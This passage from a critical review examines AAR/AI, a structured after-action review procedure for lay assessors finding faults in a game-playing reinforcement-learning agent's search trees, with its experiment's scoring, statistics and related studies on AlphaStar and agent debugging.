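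| 5 | 8 | The agent's own nexus has fallen, but the forecast is a win | Leaf evaluation |
| 6 | 15 | Three states follow identical purchases in the top lane, but one has a marine fewer there | Transition |
| 7 | 15 | The agent expects to win in the bottom lane without buying anything there, unlike in neighbouring rows | Leaf evaluation |
| 8 | 15 | The enemy has an immortal but no immortal building | Transition |
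| 9 | 15 | The enemy's nexus has fallen, but the forecast is a loss | Leaf evaluation |
| 10 | 15 | The agent's own nexus has fallen, but the forecast includes a 23% chance of winning | Leaf evaluation |

The last column classifies each fault by its description. The published list labels fault 8 as a leaf evaluation error and fault 10 as a transition error, which must be the wrong way round. Fault 8 is an immortal that could not exist, which is part of a predicted state, and fault 10 is a chance of winning a lost game, which is part of a forecast. Each function has five faults either way. The error matters only if the researchers also used those labels in their analysis, in which case each of their results by type includes one fault of the other type.

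Fault 4, for example, is in a branch where the enemy buys its first immortal building in the bottom lane. Because a building produces one unit per round, the next state can contain at most one immortal, but the picture shows two in neighbouring parts of the lane. Two would have been possible a round later. To notice the error, a participant had to remember the one-unit rule and compare the picture with the purchase before it.

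Finding fault 3 requires comparing two pictures. A nexus has lost most of its health in the predicted state for round 9 but has more health in the state that follows, which is impossible because nexuses cannot heal. In the published entry, the nexus is the enemy's in the explanation but the agent's own in the correction. The explanation is probably right, because one participant reported that the health of the enemy's bottom nexus was low and then full.

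All ten faults either break a rule of the game or contradict another part of the tree, so a participant could find them without knowing whether the agent's estimates were generally accurate. None is a forecast that is only somewhat too high or too low, although such errors could harm the agent's play as much.

The researchers also edited nine of the ten faults to make them easier to see, leaving only fault 6 as the agent had produced it. For fault 3, they lowered the health in one state and raised it in the next. For fault 4, they placed the two immortals. For fault 1, they replaced a forecast win with a forecast loss, so they largely created the contradiction in round 8 between a 99% and a 0.1% chance of winning. The game was a recording, so the edited numbers did not affect what the agent bought.

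### What only one group had

Khanna and colleagues write that the only difference between the groups was the presence or absence of AAR/AI. That difference had several parts:

- After each replay, the AAR/AI group also wrote why they thought the agent had made its decisions and what they would change.
- For every problem they marked in the tree, they answered three questions: what was wrong, why, and what they would change. The control group wrote a single description.
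- They had to finish one row of the tree before going on to another, while the control group moved between rows as they liked.
- They could give each problem a label in their own words.

The experiment tested this bundle as a whole, so it cannot show how much each part contributed to the result. The rule about rows could matter a great deal, since it discourages people from skipping around and leaving parts of the tree half-read. It would be easy to add to any display without asking questions about the agent's reasons. A third group with that rule and no extra questions would have shown how much the questions contribute.

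The seven steps that the group first published did not include the row rule or the labels either. The researchers added labels because their pilot studies had suggested that AAR/AI helped by making people search consistently, and they wanted to encourage this further. The experiment therefore tested a version of AAR/AI with extra support for searching. The version in which a facilitator asks questions and the assessor fills in index cards still has not been tested in a controlled experiment.

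The control group also did a fair amount of AAR/AI. Both groups had the tutorial, which covers the first two steps, and both predicted the agent's purchase and described what it did. Prediction may well keep people active, as the researchers hoped, but it cannot explain a difference between the groups, because both did it. The experiment also left out the final step, in which the assessor combines the separate judgements. Participants went straight from the second tree to a questionnaire about workload.

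### Scoring the reports

For each fault, participants could earn one point for marking the right place in the tree and one for describing the error correctly. A partly correct description earned half a point. With ten faults, the maximum score was 20 points.

Counting was harder than it sounds, because one report could refer to several faults and people often reported the same fault more than once. Khanna and colleagues therefore took each participant's best result for each available point, over all their reports, and ignored the repeats. For a participant *p*, the formulas are:

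Recall(p) = [ sum over j of max over r in R(p) of r_j ] / (|B| × M)

Precision(p) = [ sum over j of max over r in R(p) of r_j ] / (|R(p)| × M)

Here R(p) is the set of reports the participant submitted, |R(p)| is the number of those reports, |B| is the number of faults (10), M is the maximum points per fault (2), and r_j is what report *r* earned towards point *j*. Recall is the participant's total points divided by the points available, and precision is the same total divided by twice the number of reports.

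The paper illustrates this with three imaginary participants and three faults, so six points are available:

| Participant | Reports | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4/6 = 67% | 4/6 = 67% |
| Bob | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 = 17% | 1/4 = 25% |
| Cindy | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3/6 = 50% | 3/8 = 38% |

In her first report, Alice described fault B and marked its place, and also marked the place of fault C. In her second, she described and marked C. Her third didn't match any fault on the list. She marked C twice but got only one point for marking it. Bob described fault A correctly but marked the wrong place. Cindy marked A without describing it, and both marked and described B.

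This precision differs slightly from the usual measure, which is the share of reports that are correct. In Cindy's row, all four reports marked the place of a real fault, but three added nothing to her score, so her precision is 38%. The formula can also give a precision above 100%. If Alice had stopped after her first report, which earned three points, her precision would have been 150%. The researchers acknowledge that their formulas make it hard to compare the scores with those of other fault-finding studies.

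The list of faults creates a more serious difficulty. The researcher told participants that anything they considered a problem was a problem, but only the ten faults on the list counted as correct. A participant who objected, perhaps rightly, that the agent should have bought banelings in the top lane was following the instructions but lost precision. Low precision therefore does not mean that most reports were mistaken.

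Two researchers separately scored the same 20% of the material, agreed on 80.6%, and divided the remaining material between them. The paper does not mention any attempt to hide which group a report came from, and the three answers and the label would often have revealed it. Those answers also gave the AAR/AI group more text in which to say something correct. Some of that group's advantage in description points could come from writing more about an error that a control participant had noticed just as well. Participants marked the right place by clicking, so separate results for marking and describing would help settle this, but the paper reports only combined scores.

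### Results

The AAR/AI group did better on all three main measures. The effect size in the table is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

| Measure | AAR/AI | Control | Test | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per person | 13.2 | 6.3 | t(63) = 5.78, p < .0001 | Not given |
| Recall | 0.233 | 0.080 | t(55.7) = 4.55, p < .0001 | 1.121 (large) |
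| Precision | 0.179 | 0.116 | t(63) = 2.04, p = .046 | 0.505 (medium) |

The difference in recall is the strongest result. On average, the AAR/AI group earned about 4.7 of the 20 points and the control group 1.6. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a gap that large between groups of this size. But even the AAR/AI group missed, on average, more than three quarters of what there was to find.

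The AAR/AI group's higher recall is partly due to volume, because filing more reports gives a person more chances to hit a fault. The least active person in that group submitted nine reports, more than at least three quarters of the control group did. Some of the AAR/AI group's reports may not have been complaints. Its 33 members submitted 435 reports and used labels such as "no problem" or "ignore this" 70 times.

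Precision shows whether people were simply reporting everything. It usually falls as recall rises, and Khanna and colleagues call an increase in both "a very strong improvement". But the increase in precision is much less certain than the increase in recall. Its p-value is only just below the conventional limit of .05, and a standard correction for testing three measures would lower that limit to about .017. The safer conclusion is that AAR/AI doubled the number of reports without making them less accurate, which is still impressive because the formula penalises every report that repeats an earlier one.

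The researchers also looked at the two types of fault separately:

| Measure | AAR/AI | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, leaf evaluation faults | 0.208 | 0.075 | t(63) = 3.04, p = .0035 |
| Recall, transition faults | 0.258 | 0.086 | t(51.3) = 4.75, p < .001 |
| Precision, leaf evaluation faults | 0.100 | 0.068 | t(63) = 1.19, p = .24 |
| Precision, transition faults | 0.122 | 0.078 | t(63) = 1.59, p = .12 |

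Recall was about three times as high with AAR/AI for both types of fault, while neither difference in precision was significant. The reported test statistics for recall are 3.04 for leaf evaluation faults and 4.75 for transition faults, but the published averages and standard deviations imply about 3.6 and 4.2. Rounding can't explain the discrepancies, though both differences in recall are significant on either set of figures. The same check reproduces the test statistics for the main results.

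For each of the ten faults, more people in the AAR/AI group than in the control group found it. Fault 6, the missing marine, was the only fault that the researchers had not exaggerated. Some of the AAR/AI group found it, but nobody in the control group did. This is weak evidence that the procedure helps people find errors of natural size, because it comes from only one fault.

AAR/AI raised average recall, but individuals using it differed more in how much they found than those in the other group, with a standard deviation of 0.160 against 0.105. Oregon State University's December 2021 article *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* reports that people using AAR/AI found far more bugs "with greater consistency", which is true only relative to their higher scores.

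### Six times as likely

The paper describes AAR/AI participants as "almost six times as likely" to find any particular fault, but that figure is an odds ratio (5.889), not a ratio of probabilities.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 10% of one group and 40% of another find a fault, the odds are 10/90 and 40/60, which gives an odds ratio of six. But a person in the second group is only four times as likely to find the fault. For a given odds ratio, the gap between the two measures grows as the event becomes more common. If half of the first group found the fault, an odds ratio of six would mean that about 86% of the second group did, which is 1.7 times the first group's rate.

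Averaging widens the gap further, because the 5.889 is an average over individual faults, and a fault that hardly anyone in the control group found can have a very high odds ratio that pulls the average up. For fault 6 the ratio is undefined, because calculating it would require dividing by zero. Treating the two average recalls as simple chances of finding a fault gives an odds ratio of about 3.5.

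Dividing the average recalls (0.233 by 0.080) gives a plainer comparison, a ratio of 2.9. This isn't exactly a ratio of probabilities either, because recall includes credit for half-found faults, but "about three times as much" describes the result better than "six times as likely".

### Time and workload

The AAR/AI group spent significantly longer on both decisions (p = .025 for round 8 and p = .013 for round 15). The paper does not give the times in minutes, so readers cannot calculate how many faults each group found per hour. Some of the extra time was unavoidable because the group had more questions to answer. But spending longer with a tree also gives people more opportunity to notice things in it, and the control group might have closed part of the gap in faults found if the researchers had made them keep looking.

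The researchers propose that a procedure helps people use their effort better, but the result is equally compatible with AAR/AI getting people to make more effort by looking for longer. The difference may not matter much to someone deciding whether to use the procedure, since people find more faults either way.

Khanna and colleagues expected the procedure to feel more demanding, because the most useful explanations in their tank study had been taxing for participants. But none of the five workload ratings differed significantly, with p-values from .133 (for time pressure) to .878. They had dropped the usual sixth rating, physical demand, because the study was online.

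These ratings do not rule out that AAR/AI adds to people's mental load. Fourteen of the 65 participants did not complete the questionnaire, eight from the AAR/AI group and six from the control group. If they skipped it because they were tired, the ratings leave out the people with the heaviest load. With the remaining 51 people, the comparison could reliably detect only a large difference, of roughly 0.8 standard deviations. The researchers conclude that further study is needed on whether AAR/AI adds load and, if so, whether that load is wasted effort or useful effort spent examining the agent more closely.

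### Exaggerated faults, a small tree and low scores

The researchers defend their use of exaggerated faults by explaining that people in the pilot studies rarely found some of the natural ones. If nearly everyone in both groups had scored zero, the experiment could not have revealed a difference even if AAR/AI worked. They also varied the size of the exaggerations, saw no pattern in the results that depended on size, and point out that both groups faced the same faults.

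This defends the comparison well, but it gives weaker support to the claim that AAR/AI helps people assess real agents. Real agents' faults have not been enlarged, and the pilot results suggest that people would miss many of them whatever procedure they followed. The experiment shows that AAR/AI helps when the errors are visible to someone who looks carefully. Finding out how far this extends would require a test with unedited errors, longer sessions and more participants.

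Participants saw a small, preselected tree for a similar reason. If they had explored freely, no two of them would have seen the same explanation, and the variation would have obscured the statistical results. The researchers accept that this made the task less realistic, because participants didn't have to find where to look. Finding the right place can be hard even for people who built the system. Lam and colleagues, whose searchers had done so, compare an unguided search of the full trees to looking for a needle in a haystack.

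The researchers think the scores were low mainly because the two-hour sessions were too short. That may be true of some people in the AAR/AI group, but it is less convincing for the control group, who had the same 40-minute limit for each decision and on average stopped sooner. They had time left and either thought they had finished or had lost interest.

The vague definition of a problem is another likely cause. The researchers would not tell participants whether something they had found was a fault, because programmers aren't told which lines of code are wrong either. They concede that a definition would probably have changed the scores. It might also have changed the difference between the groups. If the researchers had told everyone to look for broken rules and contradictory forecasts, the control group would have known what to look for, and the additional questions might have helped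 less.

### Other groups' evidence

No other research group appears to have repeated the experiment. At the end of 2021, two of the project's leaders, Alan Fern and Margaret Burnett, were looking for partners to validate the method further, according to Oregon State University. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which people use explanations to find or repair an agent's faults. It cites the Oregon group's own work on AAR/AI but no test of it by anyone else.

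The closest studies concern the value of an explanation, whereas the Oregon experiment gave everyone the explanation and tested whether a procedure for reading it adds anything. In one study that Rachum and colleagues describe, non-experts judged a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship's position. The share who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90% after they saw explanations of the agent's behaviour. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which 37 people received explanations of an agent's failures and 33 did not.

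*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), a study with 234 people, tested whether critically evaluating an AI system in a debugging exercise would help people rely on it only when it was right. Instead, the exercise led people to rely on it less, possibly because they had seen its weaknesses early on. The same could happen with AAR/AI, which is meant to help people decide when to let an agent act for them. Khanna and colleagues did not ask participants when they would let the agent do so, so their experiment cannot show whether the people who found more faults would have made better decisions about using the agent or just trusted it less.

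## Successful searches and common errors

The scores in the controlled experiment count the faults people found but don't show how people looked for them. The best clues come from the labels that the 33 participants in the AAR/AI group could attach to their problem reports. They could write whatever they liked, or nothing, and one label just read "bored". Two researchers drew up eight categories and separately coded the same 20% of the labels, agreeing on 85%, and then one of them coded the rest. A label could belong to several categories.

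| Category | Example | Times used | Correlation with total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI concepts | "overestimation of ability" | More than 120 | 0.535 |
| Counting | "too many enemies" | Not given | 0.504 |
| Game concepts | "suddenly immortals" | More than 120 | 0.455 |
| Grouping | "problem", "problem2" | More than 80 | Small, negative |
| Not a problem after all | "ignore this" | 70 | Small, negative |
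| Place in the tree | "second action" | More than 30 | Small, negative |
| No real category | "abc" | More than 30 | Small, negative |
| Out of time | "no time" | 6 | Small, negative |

Labels about AI concepts, counting and game concepts were associated with higher scores. Khanna and colleagues compared these labels with the reports and, for the AI concepts, with participants' clicks, and identified a way of searching behind each label. They give examples but don't count how many people searched in each way.

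### Walking, counting and checking the rules

Reports with labels about AI concepts seemed to come from walking through the tree step by step, much as programmers review code. Participant P119 went down to the second level and looked at each item in turn. When one looked suspicious, P119 followed that branch further, then returned to the same place and carried on. P119 labelled the resulting report "bad decisions". The method is slow, but it makes it harder to accidentally skip part of the tree.

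P120 used the label "Action-prediction incompatibility" for a branch in which the agent added a baneling while assuming that the enemy would save its money. The agent's chance of winning stayed at 98%, and P120 thought it should have risen. This may not be a fault, because the estimate for a branch already accounts for the purchases in it, and 98% leaves little room for improvement. P120 scored 5 points out of 20, close to the group's average.

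Participants who used counting labels tended to check the numbers. P128 reported that there should have been nine marines but the picture showed only six. P104 made a longer calculation, labelled "troop_calculation". The agent had four marines, an immortal and a baneling against five marines and a baneling. In the predicted fight, the agent lost three marines and its baneling, while the enemy lost only a baneling. P104 thought this did not add up "if it was a fair game".

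P104's conclusion depends on how the fight should have gone as well as on arithmetic. An exploding enemy baneling could well kill three marines. The agent's own baneling killing none is stranger, though fights in this game are partly random. An audit is more reliable when the total breaks a rule, as when one new building has produced two immortals.

The third method was to look for states that are impossible in the game. P137 used the label "Nexus health" for a nexus that was almost destroyed in one state and undamaged in the next, although a nexus cannot heal. P111 compared two predictions for the bottom lane and found three more marines alive in one, even though nothing relevant had changed. They labelled this "evaluated battlefield error", proposed correcting the number to match the other prediction, and ended with 12 points.

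These methods overlap, and about half the labels about game concepts, including P111's, also belonged to the AI or counting categories. The methods suit this experiment's faults particularly well because all ten faults broke a rule or contradicted another part of the tree. Someone who instead asked whether each purchase was wise would have scored badly, even with good judgement.

### Why the labels may not have helped

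Khanna and colleagues suggest that labelling may have prompted people to explain the faults to themselves in terms of arithmetic, the game or AI. That could be true, but the correlations are poor evidence for it.

A good label may result from finding a fault. Someone who has seen a nexus recover can write "Nexus health", while someone with only a vague suspicion can write little more than "problem2". People who understood the tree better would then have better labels and higher scores even if labelling did not help them. People who made more reports also had more chances to use each kind of label and to find a fault. A fair test of labelling would need a second group using AAR/AI without labels, which the experiment did not have.

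The way the researchers seem to have calculated the correlations is also a problem. The caption to their graph describes each one as relating a participant's score within a category to the same participant's total score. If so, the total includes the category score, which tends to produce a positive correlation even if the categories are unrelated. For example, if a total consists of four unrelated parts that vary equally, each part has a correlation of 0.5 with the total.

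The order of the three correlations also means little. With 33 people, a correlation of 0.535 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.74, and one of 0.455 with anything from about 0.13 to 0.69. Individual scores also vary widely. P130, who wrote "winning percentage", scored 14, while P116, who wrote "bad prediction", scored 5, and P102, who used the counting label "number off", scored 3.

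### Seeing long-term plans

A common mistake was to credit the agent with a plan. One participant in Study One felt "certain" that the agent was "trying to destroy the bottom nexus". Another traced the agent's behaviour to a build-up of troops in the bottom lane "from the beginning". Dodge and colleagues found this certainty troubling because the agent looked only two rounds ahead.

The first participant may have been partly right. The leaf evaluation estimates how the game will end, so the agent can prefer purchases that threaten the same nexus for many rounds in a row. But it makes a new choice each round and will abandon that lane as soon as another purchase has a better estimate, while an assessor who believes the agent has a plan will expect it to stick to that plan.

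The game probably encourages this mistake. Buildings produce units every round, so a lane can keep filling with troops long after the agent last bought anything there, which looks like a sustained campaign. Human players do plan such campaigns, so a player would naturally see one here.

People make the same mistake about much simpler agents. In their second study, Hilpert and colleagues showed 34 people videos of two robots learning tasks. One had to clean a room and used a table recording how well each move had worked out from each position. It had no map and did not search ahead, but one participant described it as "calculating the right path". The other, a robotic arm, pushed a box of medication across a table. Participants had read beforehand that its rewards depended on the distances involved and on delivering the box, but they also inferred that it wanted to place the box safely for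 the patient.

These observers judged the robots' progress well. They correctly thought the cleaning robot was learning faster at first and the arm faster later. So a person can assess an agent's performance fairly accurately and still be wrong about how it works. Some of the observers' ideas may have come from the questionnaire, which asked directly about goals and knowledge.

AAR/AI can help catch this mistake, because assessors who believe the agent has a plan will make predictions about the next few rounds. If the agent changes lanes, their predictions turn out wrong. But the procedure doesn't stop assessors from deciding that the change was part of a cleverer plan.

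### Unfamiliar play

Participants in Study Two who objected to the unspent minerals in round 36 were applying a sensible habit from other strategy games, although the minerals probably made no difference by then. Players learn such habits mostly from games between people, and an agent trained by playing itself need not share them.

Much more experienced players had the same difficulty with AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program. In *The Shoutcasters, the Game Enthusiasts, and the AI* (2021), Penney, Dodge and colleagues studied how professional commentators and one of AlphaStar's opponents interpreted its games. AlphaStar had beaten the professionals TLO and MaNa 5–0 each before losing an exhibition match to MaNa.

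AlphaStar built more workers, called probes, than players thought sensible. The accepted number for gathering minerals at one base was 16, and the game's display turned red above that. AlphaStar often had more than 20. In one game against TLO it had 27, and its income was about 1,800 compared with TLO's 1,550. The commentators at first thought this was odd, since each extra worker adds less than the one before. By the exhibition match, MaNa was using 21 workers himself, and the commentator Artosis said "maybe all of us have been undermaking probes".

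Artosis checked this sensibly. Before reviewing the games, he wrote down the question of why the higher worker counts were good or bad, and then he compared the players' incomes at several points. He also thought of two possible advantages of extra workers, which were that AlphaStar could absorb the loss of a few in a raid and would have some ready to move to its next base. However, a higher income does not prove that the extra workers were worth their cost, and AlphaStar may have won for other reasons.

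Other unusual choices were harder to judge. AlphaStar rarely walled off the entrance to its base. The commentators considered this a clear mistake and did not find a good reason for it. AlphaStar also marched up narrow ramps when it could not see what was at the top. This won some fights because human opponents did not expect it, but lost others when an enemy unit blocked the ramp and split its army.

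Some of AlphaStar's play really was bad. In one game, MaNa used a single transport ship to make the agent send its whole army back and forth across the map. An assessor who had learned to assume that every strange move was good would have missed this serious weakness.

The result of a whole game is weak evidence about any single decision in it, but it can lead people to overrate or underrate an agent's decisions. MaNa, who was losing 4–0, thought during one game that AlphaStar must have a "mastermind plan", but later decided he should have won that game. The Tug of War participants knew their agent would lose and may have underrated its decisions.

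MaNa complained that he could not see any tendencies in AlphaStar's play. This may be partly because "AlphaStar" was a team of five different agents. Before generalising from one game to the next, an assessor needs to know that the same agent played both.

The "Interesting" heading on the AAR/AI index cards suits such moves, but the controlled experiment had no cards. Participants could choose "maybe" to express doubt about a problem rather than interest in a move.

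### Believing or dismissing the estimates

Experienced players in Study One seemed more willing than beginners to reject the agent's estimates, but accepting or rejecting an estimate doesn't test whether it is right. Beginners have no opinion of their own to compare with the estimate, and experienced players can easily mistake theirs for evidence.

The experienced player may be right, but disagreeing with the agent does not show that it is wrong, because Lam and colleagues thought the agent probably played better than most people with some experience of the game. A disagreement becomes useful when the assessor tests it. For example, the critic doubted that the paper tree showed the best four purchases. With the interactive tree, the critic could have added the missing purchase and seen whether the agent had discarded it, predicted the fighting badly or given the result a low value.

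The procedure does not clearly reduce this error. Asking assessors for their own expectation first prevents them from passively accepting the agent's choice, but it may also make experienced players more attached to their own. Judging by the estimates, the procedure has little effect on either kind of assessor.

### Memory, repeated reports and false alarms

One experienced participant in Study One saw little point in the cards because they were confident they would remember what had happened. Nobody tested this person's memory, so their confidence is only a possible source of error. But there is some reason for concern, because Penney and colleagues report in an earlier study that players watching a StarCraft II replay often forgot or dropped what they were investigating when a battle broke out. They also mention that people debugging spreadsheets did better when the software helped them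 keep a to-do list of leads.

A card works best as a list of things to check later. "Top lane losing to marines, check again" reminds the assessor to do something three rounds later, whereas a description of the last battle mostly repeats the recording. AAR/AI addresses the memory problem if assessors look at their earlier cards.

Many people also reported the same fault more than once, though Khanna and colleagues don't say how often. They may have forgotten their earlier reports, or the layout of the tree may have led them to repeat themselves. Fault 1, for instance, was a contradiction between neighbouring rows, so a person could notice it in one row and again in the next. AAR/AI participants had to finish each row before starting another, which may have encouraged them to report it in both.

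Reporting a fault more than once can be useful. Labels such as "problem" and "problem2" suggest that some people were tracking several similar cases, and whether an error occurs once or throughout the tree matters to a person deciding when to rely on an agent. The scoring gave no credit for repeated reports and counted each one against the participant's precision. Labels could help distinguish useful repeats from mistaken ones if assessors used the same label for the same fault and the software grouped those reports.

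False alarms are harder to count because valid complaints about strategy also earned no points. The reports also included 70 labels such as "no problem", which came from what Khanna and colleagues call "a few participants", who used the form to mark places they had checked and found to be fine.

If each of these labels belonged to a separate report that earned no points, those reports made up 16% of the AAR/AI group's total. Excluding them would raise the group's average precision only from about 0.18 to about 0.21, so most of the reports that earned no points must have been repeats, strategic objections or genuine false alarms.

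The vague instructions encouraged false alarms, and misunderstandings of the tree probably added to them, as may have happened with P120's 98%. AAR/AI offers some protection against them, since having to say what is wrong, why, and what should change gives people time to reconsider. But asking what should change also implies that something should, so an assessor who has examined a good purchase still has to propose an improvement or explain why none is needed.

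### The trouble with always asking why

Assessors using AAR/AI are asked for a reason after each set of rounds, and in the experiment they were also asked for one with every problem they reported. This assumes that they can know the reason.

While trying to make sense of AlphaStar, Artosis could find no purpose in many of its movements, and he warned himself that "you don't want to just rationalize everything". Penney and colleagues distinguish between why this agent made this move and why anyone would make it, two questions that are easy to confuse. A good player can nearly always answer the second, but that answer may have nothing to do with why the agent made the move.

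In one game, AlphaStar put up a pylon, a cheap supporting structure, inside MaNa's base. Artosis called it "about as worthless as anything could ever be", but after about eight minutes of analysis he decided that it had distracted MaNa's units for long enough to be a worthwhile sacrifice. MaNa, looking at the same game, gave the pylon no credit. Artosis may well have been right about its effect, but that does not show that AlphaStar built the pylon for this purpose or would do so again in a similar position.

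An assessor is better off with the search tree, because it contains the agent's options, predictions and estimates. Someone who answers "why" with "because the agent predicted that its marines would survive" can point to that prediction in the tree. Asking the question before showing the tree is riskier, because an assessor who has already written down a reason may search the tree for support.

P111 gave a better answer when asked why the number of marines was wrong, writing, "I'm not actually sure why, other than a misprediction". P111 had located and described the error, and could propose a correction without inventing a motive for the agent. The form could offer "I don't know" as an ordinary answer, or ask participants which part of the tree supports their reason. The group has not tested either change.

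### Knowing where it went wrong, but not how to fix it

Working out what the agent should have done instead is also difficult. In *ACTER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) tested how well lay people could do this for a simulated car that sometimes crashed on a highway. Their program finds counterfactual explanations, which show how changing a few of the car's recent actions would have prevented the crash. For example, slowing down two steps earlier might have prevented a collision.

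The researchers recruited 60 people online and divided them into two groups. Both groups studied ten crashes. One group saw which action to change and what the car should have done instead, while the other saw only which action to change. Everyone then had to identify and correct the action to change in new crashes, without explanations. The results cover nine of the ten new crashes because one did not display properly.

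| | Counterfactual explanations | Action to change only |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the right action | 42.59% | 42.22% |
| Corrected the failure | 17.03% | 18.5% |

The extra information made practically no difference. But the people who received it rated their explanations as more useful and more detailed, and said they were more confident that they understood the car (p = .034). Gajcin and Dusparic call this false confidence worrying. The evidence for it is fairly weak, because they used one-tailed tests on eight ratings, and a p-value of .034 would not be significant after correcting for eight tests. Their participants also had to remember what they had learned and apply it to new crashes, whereas AAR/AI assessors have the explanation in front of them.

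People found the right moment more than twice as often as the right remedy, and this gap between the two rows of the table is more striking than the gap between the groups. Assessors using AAR/AI are asked for a remedy at every stop, but the studies did not test whether the proposed changes would have improved the agent's play. Replaying the game from the same position with the proposed purchase would give at least a rough answer, and might teach assessors to be more careful with their advice.

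### Blaming the wrong decision

People may also correct the wrong thing when the consequences of a decision take time to appear. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 video game players commanded five aircraft in a simulated naval battle. One AI adviser recommended how many to launch in defence, and another recommended how many to send to attack. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, and each decision affected the situations that followed.

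Scores depended mainly on the timing of the defence. Players did best when they launched defensive aircraft late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. The timing of the attack mattered less, but players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late after a bad game, and did so much less often after a good one. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the attack when they should have reconsidered the defence.

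The result is suggestive, but the analysis cannot fully support that conclusion. The main comparison included only pairs of games in which a player had kept the same defensive strategy, so it could detect only changes in attack. A second comparison allowed some changes in defence and gave a similar result, but it did not measure whether players changed their attack or their defence more readily. Some players did change their defence after losing. The researchers also inferred blame from how people played. They had asked players after each game when each adviser had been wrong, but did not use those answers in this analysis.

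Tug of War has only one agent to blame, but there is a similar delay between a decision and its effects. AAR/AI shortens the delay by stopping the game every one to three rounds and showing what the agent expected to happen. This works better for a prediction about the next battle than for a building bought in round 6 that is still producing units in round 20. If the lane then collapses, the latest purchase is the easiest to blame because it is on the screen and the inner-loop questions are all about the rounds just played. To find the earlier mistake, the assessor has to go back to the old cards or replay the game.

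## Versions for longer games, teams and other agents

A two-hour session of AAR/AI covers only a few decisions, while a game of Tug of War can have 40. Participants reviewed eight in Study One and two in the controlled experiment, where Khanna and colleagues gave them much longer with each search tree. The researchers always chose which decisions to stop at. An assessor with an unfamiliar agent doesn't have that help and could spend the whole session on decisions that made no difference.

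### From a lost game to a single decision

The Oregon State group's solution was to review the whole game first. Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues (2021), in *Why did my AI Agent Lose?*, describe a visual tool that applies AAR/AI at three levels:

| Level | What the user sees | What the user writes down |
|---|---|---|
| Whole game | Charts covering every round | Which decisions deserve a closer look, and why |
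| Single decision | The replay and a short summary | A prediction, then what happened and a possible reason |
| Explanation | The search tree, mostly collapsed | Anything odd in it, its likely cause and a suggested change |

The tool has four charts. One plots the health of each nexus, two plot the troops in the top and bottom lanes, and the fourth plots the agent's estimated chances of winning with the purchases it considered each round. The summary compares what the agent predicted with what happened, so the user can skip dull stretches of the replay.

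Tabatabai and colleagues illustrate the tool with an invented user, Jane, who knows StarCraft II and wants to find out why the agent lost a game:

1. The health chart shows that the agent's bottom nexus started losing health quickly in round 13.
2. The troop charts show balanced forces in the top lane, but a growing enemy advantage in the bottom lane from about round 11.
3. The summary for round 11 shows that the enemy bought nine marine buildings in the bottom lane. The agent had predicted a single immortal building.
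4. Jane predicts that the agent will respond in the bottom lane in round 12. In the replay, it buys in the top lane.
5. The tree for round 12 gives most purchases, in either lane, a 98% to 99% chance of winning. Jane concludes that the agent underestimated the threat and recommends more training on similar positions.

Working backwards from the damage is better than stopping every few rounds because it keeps Jane from blaming whatever the agent happened to buy in round 13.

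Jane's third step is less sound. If the summary takes its prediction from the search tree, the single immortal building is the reply the agent considered most damaging, not a forecast. The agent must then have either discarded the nine marine buildings before its search or rated them less harmful than one immortal building. Either would be a serious error, and a more specific one than missing a threat, but Jane would have to open the tree for round 11 to find out which one the agent made.

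Starting from the whole game also weakens the prediction step. When Jane predicts a purchase in the bottom lane, she already knows that the agent lost the game through that lane. Her prediction therefore mostly reflects what the agent should have done, given how the game ended, and is a poor test of how well she understands the agent.

Jane then looks for other problems and sees in the fourth chart that the agent's estimates swing wildly from round 13. In the tree for that round, two purchases that differ by one marine building have estimated chances of winning of 98.7% and 0.5%. She blames the transition function. She could be right, but a bad leaf evaluation would produce the same contradiction, as it did in one of the faults in the controlled experiment. Comparing the two predicted states would help, because the leaf evaluation is more likely to be at fault if they are nearly identical.

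Tabatabai and colleagues based Jane's scenario on their agent's real behaviour, but they did not test the tool on users. Its writers knew the agent and the charts, so the scenario shows that an assessor could trace the defeat to a suspicious decision, but not how many lay assessors would do so. The tool's page in XAITK, an online collection of explainable-AI software, is titled *After Action Review for AI (AARfAI)*. It presents a demonstration video as evidence that the review steps make such a tool more useful, but a video by the developers cannot establish that. The page also describes the benefits as "believed to be domain-independent", although the interface works only with Tug of War.

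### Experts with the same kind of tree

The five developers and designers in the case study by Lam and colleagues had the same problem of deciding which rounds to examine. They did not use AAR/AI, and chose rounds from lost games largely by intuition.

The developers' expertise helped most after they had found a flaw. For example, they suggested that the agent had predicted a nexus would regain health because it usually won late in its training, and so rarely saw its own nexus close to falling. Similarly, they suggested that immortals appeared without a building because the agent seldom used immortals in that lane. In another tree, both players bought only in the top lane in two branches, yet the agent predicted a different number of marines in the bottom lane for each branch. The developers proposed adding training examples to teach the agent that purchases in one lane don't change the other.

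One flaw may have been in the search procedure rather than in a neural network. The agent predicted that its nexus would have almost no health left in round 26, which should have meant defeat. But the predicted health was not exactly zero, so the search continued to round 27 and assigned this impossible state some chance of winning. The agent then used that value to compare its current options, so it could rank a losing purchase above a better one. Lam and colleagues point out that ordinary code could have prevented this by treating such a low number as zero and ending the branch. A lay assessor could report that the agent predicted a win in a lost game, but would be unlikely to know which part of the program to repair.

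Experts and lay people never did the same task, so the case study doesn't show that experts find more faults. It also has a weakness that Jane shares, because people who start from defeats will miss faults in games that the agent won, perhaps by luck.

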